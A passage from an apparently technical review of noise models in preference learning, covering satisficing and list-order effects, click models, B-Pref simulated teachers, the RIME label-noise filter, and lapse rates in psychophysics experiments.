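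A system that applies the symmetric channel to the first reader becomes almost certain of an arbitrary answer. With three options and α = 0.7, each click on A multiplies the odds of A against B by eight, and each click on B divides them by eight. After 100 questions in random order, the two totals will typically differ by about eight clicks by chance. The system then calculates odds of around 17 million to one, and it is as likely to favour B as A.

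Position records can distinguish this reader, who takes the first acceptable paper, from a biased guesser. The guesser sometimes clicks on C, most often when it is on top, but this reader never clicks on C.

This way of choosing goes back to 1955, when Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, questioned whether people could make the calculations that economic theory assumed. He proposed that people often examine alternatives one at a time and take the first that reaches their "aspiration level", the point above which an outcome counts as satisfactory. Economists call this satisficing. Simon's main example is the sale of a house, where the owner must accept or reject each offer before the next arrives. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, and the owner takes whichever comes first.

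Simon points out that the theory makes a definite prediction only if we know the order in which a person examines the options. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another, but if there are two, we can't predict which the player will find first. A printed list removes some of this uncertainty if people read it from the top.

His account also makes it harder to say what counts as an error. In an appendix, he works out the best policy for a seller who knows how likely different future offers are, which is to accept any offer above what they can expect to get by waiting. By the same logic, a reader who clicks on B without looking further may be choosing sensibly, given the effort of reading on. A noise model that takes A as the intended choice will count this click as an error because A is the best paper, even if finding it wasn't worth the extra reading.

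Simon suggests that aspiration levels may also change, rising when people easily find satisfactory options and falling when they don't. This makes answers depend on earlier questions, which the symmetric channel rules out, but it gives the system something to learn from. If the reader's standard is above B a quarter of the time, they pick A every time that happens and half the time otherwise. That adds up to 62.5% of the time, so A eventually emerges as the favourite. Simon based his proposals on what he called casual empiricism and did not claim that people always choose this way.

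### Choice from lists

Economists usually describe a chooser by a rule that assigns a choice to every set of options. Rubinstein and Salant replace the set with a list, so the choice can depend on the order of the options. Position can be ignored in the strict sense if the rule has order invariance, which means that rearranging the list never changes the choice.

Rubinstein and Salant then study a different condition, partition independence. A person could cut a list in two at any point, choose from each part, and then choose between the two winners in their original order. A rule is partition independent if this always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that the condition is equivalent to requiring that deleting an unchosen option never changes the choice.

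Their main theorem is that anyone who meets the condition ranks the options, possibly with ties, and picks one from the highest-ranked group. For each tied group, they either always take the first member on the list or always take the last. List order can therefore affect the choice only by breaking ties, and it has no effect if there are none.

The theorem covers the reader who takes the first acceptable paper. In Rubinstein and Salant's version, this reader has a strict ranking of all the papers and takes the last one if none is acceptable. But the theorem represents the reader as dividing the papers into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, and being indifferent within each. Both descriptions imply the same choice from every possible list. So if the standard stays fixed, shuffling the list and recording positions can't reveal which of two papers in the same group the reader prefers.

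The theorem does not apply to the reader who adds 3 to the top paper. From the list C, B, A they choose A. If the site removes C, which they didn't want, B moves to the top, its value rises from 9 to 12, and they choose B. Rubinstein and Salant call this behaviour place-dependent rationality and suggest it may be reasonable when place carries information, as it does in search results. If a site shuffles its list, place carries no information, but readers who don't know about the shuffling may still rely on it.

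The theory also explains how choices can look noisy when an observer sees them but not the lists they were made from. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a shopper who looks for a camera at one of several online retailers, all of which list the same models in different orders. The shopper may follow a fixed rule and still appear to choose at random. A learner that fits α to such data would count the variation as carelessness, although the shopper always makes the same choice from the same list.

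Rubinstein and Salant propose a test for cases where the order of the options was not recorded. A person is partition independent if and only if, for every way of randomising the order, adding options to the set never raises the probability of choosing an option that was already there. Partition-independent choice and the symmetric channel both pass this test, so passing it does not show that the channel is right, but failing it would count against both.

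A simple noise model can fail even when the order of the options doesn't affect choices. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) discusses the compromise effect, the tendency to favour an option that lies between two extremes. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to choose the good one. Offered the good one, the excellent one and an outstanding one for $25, they are more likely to choose the excellent one. A person who always takes the middle price will do so in any order, so shuffling the list changes nothing, and the system has to vary which products it offers together.

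### Why short lists might be safer

Pallone and colleagues give no reason why order should matter less in small sets, but two possible reasons come from models of search. The first is that people may read the whole of a short list. *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ulku, 2020) describes people who search down a list to a random depth and then choose, with some randomness, among the options they have reached. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reader always reads exactly three papers and picks the best of them. If the list has three papers, their order has no effect. If it has ten in random order, the best paper is among the first three 30% of the time.

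On this account, a list is short if it is no longer than the depth people reach, so three papers may be too many for an impatient reader. If the reader stops after one, two or three papers with equal probability, and the site shuffles the list, A gets 67% of the clicks, B gets 22% and C gets 11%. B gets twice as many as C because it also wins when the reader has seen B and C but not A. The symmetric channel fails again, but less badly than for the reader who takes the first acceptable paper, because the full ranking can still be recovered from the shares.

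The other reason is that people can directly compare every pair of options in a short list. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (Valkanova, 2024) models a person who looks at one option, compares it with another, and either moves to it or stays. The probability of moving depends on the options but not on earlier comparisons. Eventually the person stops and chooses the option they are looking at. People mostly compare neighbours, so rearranging the options can make some comparisons impossible.

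Valkanova proves that, without time pressure, this does not affect a person's choices if and only if their process is reversible. A process is reversible if, in the long run, the person moves from A to B as often as from B to A, for every pair of options. The result assumes that the person can still reach all the same options, either directly or through others.

An example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a person's comparisons go in a circle, so that they move from A to B, from B to C and from C to A with probability 0.4 each, and in the opposite directions with probability 0.1 each. If they can compare all three pairs, each option gets a third of the choices. If A and C are too far apart to compare, the person still tends to move from A to B and from B to C, but can no longer move directly from C back to A. A's share then falls to 5% and B's to 19%, while C's rises to 76%.

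Circular preferences this strong may be rare, but the example shows that position can matter even with three options. Time pressure is a more common concern. A person who stops early is likely to choose something near where they started, and Valkanova's model predicts that the starting point can then matter a good deal.

Her results also count against the symmetric channel when order is harmless. People who are reversible and can compare every pair follow Luce's formula, which underlies the logit, but the symmetric channel violates Luce's axiom. So, within this model, the people for whom a designer can most safely ignore the order of options do not make symmetric errors.

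### Click models

Researchers who study how search engines learn from clicks on ranked lists usually model order explicitly. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) describes two influential starting points: Richardson's examination hypothesis, which underlies the position-based model, and the cascade model of Craswell and colleagues.

Let γ be the probability that an item attracts a user who examines it, and θ_k the probability that the user examines place k. *CLAX* (2025), a paper on fitting click models, states the position-based model in logarithms. Without them, it is

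P(click on item d in place k) = θ_k × γ_d

In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. The probability of a click in place k is therefore

P(click in place k) = γ_k × (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_(k−1))

where γ_k now refers to the item in place k. If γ can only be 1 or 0, this is the reader who takes the first acceptable paper.

Suppose that A, B and C have attraction probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and that users examine the three places with probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The models then give these click probabilities:

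| Order | Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Position-based | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| A, B, C | Cascade | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | Position-based | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | Cascade | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Average over all six orders | Position-based | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Average over all six orders | Cascade | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Under the position-based model, an item's neighbours don't affect its clicks, so shuffling recovers the true ratios of 6 to 4 to 1. Under the cascade model, an attractive item reduces clicks on every item below it. Shuffling still preserves the ranking in this example, but A gets 1.7 times as many clicks as B instead of 1.5.

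Neither model yields symmetric errors after shuffling, even though examination in the position-based model depends only on an item's position. This is because users in these models judge each item by itself, have no single intended choice, and may leave without clicking. In the cascade model, the probability of at least one click is the same for every order (0.78 here). *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) points out that all arrangements of the same items are therefore equally good if the aim is only to get a click.

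The cascade model allows at most one click per list. *Cascading Bandits* (2015) acknowledges that the model cannot explain users who click on several items and that extended models fit the data better, but defends it as simple and reasonably accurate. The one-click limit does not matter for a question that asks for a single choice.

The position-based model's weak point is its assumption that θ_k is the same for all searches. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* proposes a version in which θ_k depends on the query. If θ_k does vary this way, a designer who measures position effects on one kind of question cannot assume they carry over to another.

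### The cost of searching over orders

A system that drops symmetry must choose the order of the options as well as the options themselves, so, as Pallone and colleagues note, it must search over permutations instead of combinations. Their simulations draw 15 candidates for each question. With three slots, there are 455 possible sets but 2,730 ordered questions, six times as many. With ten slots, there are 3,003 possible sets but almost 11 billion ordered questions. An exhaustive search is thus feasible for short lists, where order probably matters least, but not for long ones.

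For biased guessing, the search may not be worthwhile anyway. In the two-paper example, the best question puts a paper with a 52% chance of being the intended choice above one with a 48% chance. This yields 0.546 bits, compared with 0.545 for a pair with even odds. Even if all the blind picks went to the top, choosing the best arrangement would add less than 0.01 bits. A designer can therefore select the options as if the noise were symmetric, shuffle them, and use the recorded positions only when updating.

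## Simulations with artificial respondents

In a simulation, a computer program takes the place of the person. The researcher chooses the program's preferences and its noise model, and therefore knows which answers are errors and can measure how quickly a learner recovers the preferences. Such an experiment can show how a learner behaves if the noise model is true, or if it is false in a way the researcher has chosen, but not whether people answer as the program does.

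### Simulated readers of physics papers

Pallone and colleagues tested their theory on a catalogue of 13,108 papers that physicists posted to the condensed-matter section of arXiv.org in 2014. A topic model turned each paper into a short list of numbers. They set the prior over readers' weights by fitting a bell curve to a sample of the papers, reasoning that authors are also readers and write about what interests them. They acknowledge that this would not suit every catalogue.

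The simulated reader answered through the symmetric channel, with α = 0.7 in the main comparison. For each question, the system drew 15 papers at random and searched them for the best pair or triple to offer. Pallone and colleagues compared entropy pursuit with the "knowledge gradient" policy, which aims directly at correctly predicting which of two random papers the reader would choose. They measured remaining entropy and wrong predictions for both policies, averaged over 100 runs.

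Entropy pursuit and the knowledge gradient each did better on the measure it is designed to improve, but the differences were small at every level of noise and prior information. The amount of computation differs far more. With two-paper questions, entropy pursuit evaluates 105 pairs, while the knowledge gradient checks each of the 105 against 105 possible test questions, or 11,025 combinations. With the same amount of computation, entropy pursuit could search 149 papers instead of 15. Pallone and colleagues think it very likely that entropy pursuit would then do better, but they did not run that comparison.

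Pallone and colleagues also varied the number of options. Entropy fell faster with three options than with two, as the capacity formula implies when α is fixed. But three-way questions reduced wrong predictions faster than pairs only when noise was low and the prior was weak, a combination they call "fairly optimistic". Pairs did better when noise was high or the prior was already informative. With high noise, the system learned nothing about the reader from three-way questions.

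The channel alone cannot explain why the three-way questions failed. At α = 0.3, for example, an answer can carry 0.12 bits with three options and 0.07 bits with two. Pallone and colleagues say only that both policies were "aggressive" with three options. The system estimated its beliefs by random sampling and chose from only 15 papers, and these approximations may have contributed to the failure.

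The simulation keeps α fixed as options are added, but Pallone and colleagues expect real reliability to fall. If it does, even these results overstate how well three-way questions perform. Pallone and colleagues recommend pairs as "robust and reliable" until designers have estimated the noise.

### The B-Pref teachers

Simulated respondents are also common in preference-based reinforcement learning. There, an agent, such as a simulated robot, learns by trial and error from a reward model trained on comparisons of short clips. Collecting those comparisons from people is slow, so researchers often used a program that always chose the better clip. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced this program with a set of programs that make mistakes. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes *B-Pref* as the first benchmark for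 comparing such methods consistently without expensive human feedback.

The benchmark uses tasks that already have a reward function, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The teacher receives two clips of 25 or 50 time steps, adds up the reward in each, and goes through four steps:

1. If neither total reaches a threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, it answers "equal".
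3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the logit formula. A multiplier β sets how sharply it tells values apart, and a discount factor can make it short-sighted by giving later time steps more weight.
4. With probability ε, it records the opposite of that preference.

When β is infinite and the other faults are off, only the flip remains, and the teacher is a symmetric channel with α = 1 − 2ε. With a finite β, the last two steps are equivalent to the combined model that Christiano and colleagues used, a logit with a random-answer rate of 2ε.

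With a discount factor of 0.9, a short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight. If the teacher has no other fault, it will misjudge the same pairs every time, so repeating the question doesn't help.

Lee and colleagues simulate teachers with one fault each, plus an Oracle teacher with none. Stoc uses the logit with β = 1, Mistake flips 10% of answers (the appendix prints 0, apparently a slip), and Myopic has a discount factor of 0.9. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are 10% of the total reward the agent currently gets, on average, in a clip of the same length, so these two teachers become more demanding as the agent improves.

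### Random picks, ties and skips

A person who can't decide between two clips might pick one at random, declare a tie or skip the question, and each response affects the training data differently.

| Response | What the dataset stores | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | A win for one clip, chosen by chance | Pushes the two scores apart in a random direction |
| Declared tie | Half a win for each clip | Pulls the two scores together |
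| Skip | Nothing | None |

Training penalises the reward model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the recorded winner. For a tie, the penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible winners, and it is smallest when the model scores the clips equally. Random picks by many people on the same pair would produce the same average penalty as one declared tie. But a system rarely asks about the same pair many times, and a single random pick looks just like a firm preference.

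This equivalence holds only if people pick at random on near-ties. The symmetric channel spreads random picks over all pairs, including the easy ones. At λ = 0.2, an obviously better clip still wins only 90% of the time. A logit model that fits these labels will put the odds at nine to one however large the real difference is, and so underestimate large differences.

The Skip teacher in B-Pref drops a pair of very poor clips from the data even if one is clearly less bad, but keeps two good clips that are almost equal and picks a winner. Lee and colleagues at one point describe this teacher as skipping "queries with similar behaviors", but their algorithm skips pairs based on quality, not closeness. The "can't say" button discussed earlier would instead remove exactly the answers that people would otherwise give at random.

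On Quadruped, a task in which a four-legged figure learns to walk, Lee and colleagues got better results from Equal and Skip than from Oracle. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *RIME* with PEBBLE, one of the algorithms in the benchmark. It scored 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. They ran each test only five times and the Oracle scores had a standard deviation of 194, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A plausible reason is that Oracle picks a winner even when the totals are almost identical, and training then pushes the two scores apart for no good reason.

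Lee and colleagues also found that the agent did best when the system asked about the pairs its reward model was least sure of, even though the Equal teacher marked more of those pairs as ties. None of their teachers picks at random only on near-ties, so the benchmark doesn't compare the three responses directly.

### The cost of flipped labels

Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE and an older type of algorithm, PrefPPO, often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, but they show this in graphs, whereas Cheng and colleagues give numbers for PEBBLE at several flip rates. The table lists scores of up to 1,000 for the walking tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks, which are pressing a button and hammering in a screw. The scores without flips come from a separate set of runs.

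| Task | Labels | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

The effect of a given flip rate depends heavily on the task. Flipping 10% of labels halves the score on Quadruped but makes little difference on Button Press, where success collapses at 20%. The Hammer results vary too much between runs for a small effect to be visible.

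Part of the problem is that PEBBLE trains its reward model on the pure logit formula, which barely allows for mistakes on easy pairs. According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), flips at a constant rate create labels "that no reward function can explain".

Label smoothing, a common remedy, replaces a certain win with a 95% win. Lee and colleagues found that it helped only marginally against 10% flips. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 30% flips, PEBBLE scored 425 on Walker with smoothing and 431 without it. But these tests are weak evidence on whether modelling the noise helps. Lee and colleagues present smoothing as the method of Christiano and colleagues, who instead put the random answers into the model's prediction. Their 5% floor on each prediction caps the penalty for a contradictory label at about 3. Smoothing has no such cap, so a flipped label on an easy pair can still change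 the model a lot.

### RIME's filter

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, adds a filter to PEBBLE. The filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

The filter calculates a penalty of −ln P for each label, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. It keeps the label in the training set if the penalty is below a moving threshold, and reverses the label if the penalty is above about 6.9 (P below 0.001). It leaves out labels with penalties in between. The threshold includes an allowance that shrinks during training, so that the filter doesn't reject correct labels because the agent has started to behave in new ways. By the end of training on Walker, the filter keeps only labels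 to which the model gives a probability of at least 38%. On Button Press the figure is 49%, so the filter discards nearly every label that contradicts the model.

Filtering labels by the reward model's own predictions is risky if the model starts out wrong, because the filter will then reject the labels that could correct it. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the model a "warm start" by training it, before any teacher feedback, to predict how novel each state is. The same novelty signal guides the agent's early exploration. On Walker, with 1,000 labels and 30% of them flipped, the full method scored 741. It scored 457 without the warm start, 492 without the filter's lower threshold and 693 without the reversals.

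With 20% of labels flipped and the label numbers in the table above, RIME scored 806 on Walker, 400 on Quadruped and 92% on Button Press, compared with 490, 171 and 22% for PEBBLE. With 30% flipped, RIME's advantage depends on having enough labels.

| Task, with 30% of labels flipped | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, twice the labels | RIME | RIME, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 230 | 431 | 493 | 741 |
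| Quadruped | 125 | 165 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 18% | 22% | 39% | 80% |

On Hammer, RIME scored 2% with 20,000 labels, against 16% for PEBBLE, but with 80,000 labels it reached 58%, while PEBBLE scored 9%. Filtering doesn't create information, and by the capacity formula a label carries at most 0.53 bits at a 10% flip rate and 0.12 bits at 30%, so doubling the number of labels cannot make up for a rise in the flip rate from 10% to 30%.

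Cheng and colleagues also looked for the flip rate at which RIME fails, and judged it to be 45% on Walker and 40% on Cheetah, a running task, even with ten times as many labels. At 50% flips, where labels contain no information, RIME still scored 217 on Walker with 10,000 labels. Scores around 200 on this task, including PEBBLE's 230 above, are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from its teacher.

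### Errors that depend on the clips

RIME handles labels flipped at a constant rate well because many of the flips fall on easy pairs, where they are easy to detect. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests RIME on errors that depend on the clips. One simulated teacher errs on clips that look alike, another errs on the pairs about which the reward model is least certain, and a hybrid teacher combines the two. The table gives RIME's average score over five runs when 30% of labels are wrong.

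| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Where the reward model is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On a mixture of the two | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Concentrated errors did more harm than random flips on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker. Most of these averages have standard deviations above 100, so only the larger differences are informative. The Walker score for random flips is about half of the 741 that Cheng and colleagues reported, although Li and colleagues say they followed the same set-up.

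Li and colleagues also ran three algorithms without a noise filter, including PEBBLE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A filter designed for symmetric errors can therefore be worse than no filter when the errors are not symmetric.

The teacher that errs where the reward model is uncertain is a harsher test than an undecided person would be. It gets wrong all of the 30% of pairs on which the model is least certain, whereas a person guessing on those pairs would be right half the time. Its errors also depend on the model's uncertainty rather than on what a person finds difficult. A half-trained reward model may score two clips equally even though a person can easily tell them apart. The teacher that errs on similar clips is more realistic, and Li and colleagues suggest that its errors can do less harm because similar clips usually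 earn similar rewards, so getting their order wrong misleads the reward model less.

Li and colleagues used vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text, as teachers. On CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time. An agent trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained with the same proportion of random flips scored −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its answers led to a worse score than random flips did (−158 against −22), although they ran the larger models only once each.

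### Simulated errors and human errors

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics each compared clips of a one-legged figure being trained to do a backflip. They gave 100 answers per algorithm, without knowing which algorithm had produced each pair. Their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts nearly 40% of the time, yet the figure trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips.

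These are unlikely to have been symmetric errors. If they were, each answer would carry at most 0.03 bits, and all 100 together about 3 bits, enough to distinguish only eight equally likely possibilities. More likely, the students' answers were much more reliable on clear cases than on close ones, or the students reasonably judged attempts by different criteria from those in the experts' reward function. Cheng and colleagues warn that the B-Pref noise models may differ from human noise and call for simulations that match it more closely.

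*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even higher disagreement in two datasets of human comparisons for a simulated robotic hand that manipulates a pen. The labels contradict the task's reward function in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random answers alone can't explain this, since a person who always guesses is wrong only half the time. Unless the labels or the reward function contain a systematic mistake, people were judging the clips by a different standard. The paper treats the disagreement as noise and imitates it by corrupting labels on Quadruped, where all the preference-based methods it tested got worse as the noise approached 50%. That experiment shows what happens when labels lose their information, but not what happens when they consistently favour something else.

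Researchers still use the B-Pref teachers, often with few changes. *Residual Reward Models* tests flip rates of 10% and 15% alongside a logit teacher. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the teachers to a format in which people judge one clip at a time. It uses flip rates of 10% and 20%, with similar settings for skips, ties and short-sightedness. Lee and colleagues offered no human data to support their original flip rate of 10%.

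Some recent simulations do not flip answers at a constant rate. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the simulated person adds a random error to the value of each option and then picks the one that seems better. If the errors follow a bell curve, the person chooses wrongly 24% of the time when the real difference equals one standard deviation of the error, and 2% of the time when it is three times as large. The paper scores its learner against the noiseless preferences, so a high score means the learner has recovered what the simulated person wants and not just predicted their mistakes. Li and colleagues simulate the errors of non-experts but leave to future work the user studies that would show how often real non-experts make them.

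## Laboratory experiments on random answers

The programs in these simulations err at whatever rate the researcher sets. To find out whether people err at a constant rate, an experimenter needs to know which answers are wrong. This is easiest in perception experiments, because the right answer is a physical fact. If a listener hears two tones and says the lower one is higher, the experimenter can count the mistake without knowing anything about the listener's preferences.

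### The accuracy cap

In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears two stimuli and has to say which one is the target, such as the higher of two tones. The experimenter varies how easy the target is to detect and plots the proportion of correct answers against it. This curve, called the psychometric function, starts at chance level and rises as the task gets easier. It often levels off a little below the 100% it would reach if noise in the senses were the only source of error, because people also blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key. Psychologists call these errors lapses and usually assume they are equally likely on easy and hard trials.

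Suppose that a person picks at random among m options with probability λ and otherwise pays attention. If a(x) is their accuracy when attentive, for a signal of strength x, then

P(correct) = (1 − λ)a(x) + λ/m

On an impossible trial, a(x) is 1/m, so accuracy is 1/m whatever the value of λ, the share of random answers. On an obvious trial, a(x) is 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum, 1 − λ(m − 1)/m. With two options and 5% random answers, the maximum is 97.5%, because half of the random answers are correct on average.

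Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, write the same curve with a guess term and a lapse term. The guess term is the accuracy at the bottom of the curve, 1/m. The lapse term, λ, is the gap between the cap and 100%, so it corresponds to the error rate ε, not the random-answer rate. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, use "lapse rate" for the random-answer rate. With two options, a lapse rate of 5% therefore means a cap of 95% in the first paper and 97.5% in the second.

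The symmetric channel is the special case in which a(x) is always 1 and lapses are the only errors. Perception researchers would reject this case because accuracy depends on the strength of the signal. These experiments test the weaker claim that people make random errors at a constant rate, in addition to errors that depend on difficulty.

### Catch trials

Lapses affect accuracy most on obvious trials and not at all on impossible ones, so their rate can be estimated only from easy trials. An experimenter can include enough strong signals to see where the curve levels off, or can add catch trials, which are questions with an obvious answer, throughout the session. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so the estimate of the lapse rate λ is twice the proportion of errors on catch trials. *Psychophysics with children* (2018) gives a lapse rate of 12.5% for one error in 16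 catch trials and 25% for two.

Most participants in that study made no errors on the 16 catch trials, but someone who answers at random 12.5% of the time still has a 36% chance of making none. At λ = 5%, even 100 catch trials give an estimate with a standard error of about three percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes nearly 1,000 trials.

Witton and colleagues put the lapse rate of trained adults at about 5% or less, but in a study of 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 who compared the pitch of tones, the average child got 19% of the easy catch trials wrong. The standard deviation was 15 percentage points, so a single rate would describe few of these children well. Witton and colleagues treat the 19% as a lapse rate and note that the 10% lapse rate in one of their simulations is only half as high. But they define a lapse as a trial on which the child has a 50% chance of being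 right, so 19% errors would mean that 38% of answers were random, and the simulated rate would be about a quarter of the average child's.

They also point out two ways in which catch trials can mislead. An obvious question among difficult ones may make the participant more alert, so that they do better on it than usual. The method also assumes that lapses are equally common at every level of difficulty and throughout the session, but a researcher testing the symmetric model is trying to find out whether this is true.

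A low cap on accuracy can come from the difficulty of the task rather than inattention. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* (2014) fitted a curve for three options, with chance at one third, and let the lapse term rise to 60%. Some of the children could not hear even the largest difference in pitch, so for them the lapse term measured how hard the task was, even on questions the experimenters considered easy.

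In preference learning, the equivalent of a catch trial is a question whose answer the system can safely assume, such as a choice between two identical products at different prices. Such questions are harder to write for papers or essays, where a surprising answer may reflect unusual taste.

### What happens when a model omits lapses

Wichmann and Hill show that a single lapse can greatly distort the estimated slope of a fitted curve. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of up to 50 trials, each with a different signal strength. In the easiest block, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one, has to guess and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to approach 100%, the wrong answer reduces its estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, nearly halving the observer's apparent sensitivity to changes in the signal. If the lapse term can vary, the estimated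 slope is 1.062 and the estimated lapse term is 1.4%.

This happens because the fitting method picks the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. If a curve is almost at 100% for the easiest signal, an error there has a probability near zero, which outweighs a good fit everywhere else. With the cap fixed at 100%, only flattening the whole curve can make the error more probable. The pure logit model of choice has the same weakness. Suppose a person answers at random 4% of the time and otherwise follows the logit formula. On a pair whose values differ by 10/γ, they err 2% of the time. A logit model without random answers can match this rate only if γ is reduced by 61%. It then predicts 40% mistakes on a pair whose values differ by 1/γ (using the original γ), while the person actually errs 28% of the time.

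Adding a lapse term creates a different problem if the data contain too few easy trials, because a steep curve with lapses and a shallow curve without them can then fit almost equally well. In *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, May and Solomon (2013) refitted data from earlier experiments in which people judged which of two patterns had the higher contrast. They estimated a lapse term for 14 curves, and it was practically zero for seven and between 0.7% and 8% for the others. One observer's estimates ranged from practically zero to 8% across four conditions. The rate may really differ between tasks, but May and Solomon warn that many of the data sets had no points on the flat part of the curve, so the estimates are imprecise. For another observer, adding a lapse term of 6.5% raised the slope parameter from 1.21 to 6.70.

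Wichmann and Hill deal with this by restricting the lapse term to between 0 and 6%. They write that an observer with a higher rate needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". This is reasonable advice for a laboratory with a few trained volunteers, but a recommender system cannot replace its users. The 6% limit suits trained adults but would be far too low for the schoolchildren above.

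Witton and colleagues simulated how lapses affect a short adaptive test, in which the questions get harder after two correct answers and easier after each mistake. The simulated listener's true threshold was 10, and a lower threshold means better hearing. The average estimate was 14.1 without lapses, 15.3 with 5% random answers and 16.5 with 10%. Most of the error arose because the test was short. But the lapses matter when researchers compare groups, because two groups with identical hearing will appear to differ if one is less attentive.

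### Several options

With two options there is only one wrong answer, so experiments of this kind can't test whether errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, set out a model for any number of options:

P(answer i) = (1 − λ) × exp(w_i·x) / Σ exp(w_j·x) + λu_i

Here x describes the stimulus, w_i is a list of weights for answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers j. On attentive trials the observer follows the logit formula. On other trials they draw an answer from a fixed distribution u that does not depend on the stimulus. Bak and Pillow can also treat a failure to respond as one more answer, so that omissions remain in the data.

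Their model does not require u to be flat, and obvious questions can show whether it is. Suppose λ is 10% and a lapsing observer picks A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. The answers to obvious questions would then be:

| Correct answer | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 3% | 92% |

Under the model, each wrong answer is equally common whichever other answer is correct. For example, if A gets 5% of the answers when B is correct, it also gets 5% when C is correct. If that pattern fails, the errors depend on the stimulus, and no choice of u will make the model fit. If the pattern holds but some wrong answers are more common than others, people do answer at random, but not uniformly.

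Bak and Pillow use the model to choose the most informative stimulus for each trial, much as Pallone and colleagues choose sets of papers. They tested their method on recordings of macaques that judged the direction of motion from several alternatives. In simulated experiments based on these data, the method needed substantially fewer trials than choosing stimuli at random. The model is therefore useful for designing experiments, but this result is not evidence that people's random answers are uniform.

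### Lapses that change with reward

If lapses are simply moments of inattention, their rate should not depend on how the rewards for correct answers differ between the two sides. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) tested this on rats in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*. The rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or both, for one second, and had to judge whether the rate was above or below 12.5 per second. They went to the right port to report a high rate and the left port to report a low one, and received a drop of water if they were correct.

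Across 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the average lapse rate was 21% for clicks, 17% for flashes and 6% when the two came together. Each figure is the sum of the lapse rates at both ends of the curve, so it estimates λ if the rats were guessing. Allowing for lapses improved the fit for 15 of the 17 rats by the stricter of two statistical criteria, and for all 17 by the other. A model with a separate lapse rate for each type of trial, rather than a single rate for each rat, fit best for 13 rats by the stricter criterion and for all 17 by the other.

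Assuming a single lapse rate also made the rats' senses look better than is possible. An animal's performance with sight alone and sound alone sets a theoretical limit on how precisely it can judge the stimulus rate by combining them. When Pisupati and colleagues ignored lapses, or assumed the same lapse rate for every type of trial, the rats appeared to beat this limit. When they let the lapse rate vary between types of trial, the rats performed at the limit.

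Pisupati and colleagues tested whether rats lapsed less on trials with both clicks and flashes just because the combination was harder to ignore. They added trials in which the clicks varied as before but the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help. These trials were as noticeable as the ordinary combined ones, and a rat could not tell the two apart without paying attention. The lapse rate was still higher when the flashes were uninformative, which inattention alone does not explain.

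Their explanation is that the rats are exploring, because an animal that isn't sure what each action is worth can gain by occasionally trying the one that looks worse. In their model, the rat chooses between left and right by applying the logit formula to the expected reward from each side, and it chooses more randomly when it is more uncertain about these rewards. However obvious the stimulus is, the difference in expected reward can't exceed the size of the reward, so the chance of a wrong choice never falls to zero. The curve therefore has a cap even though the model contains no blind picks.

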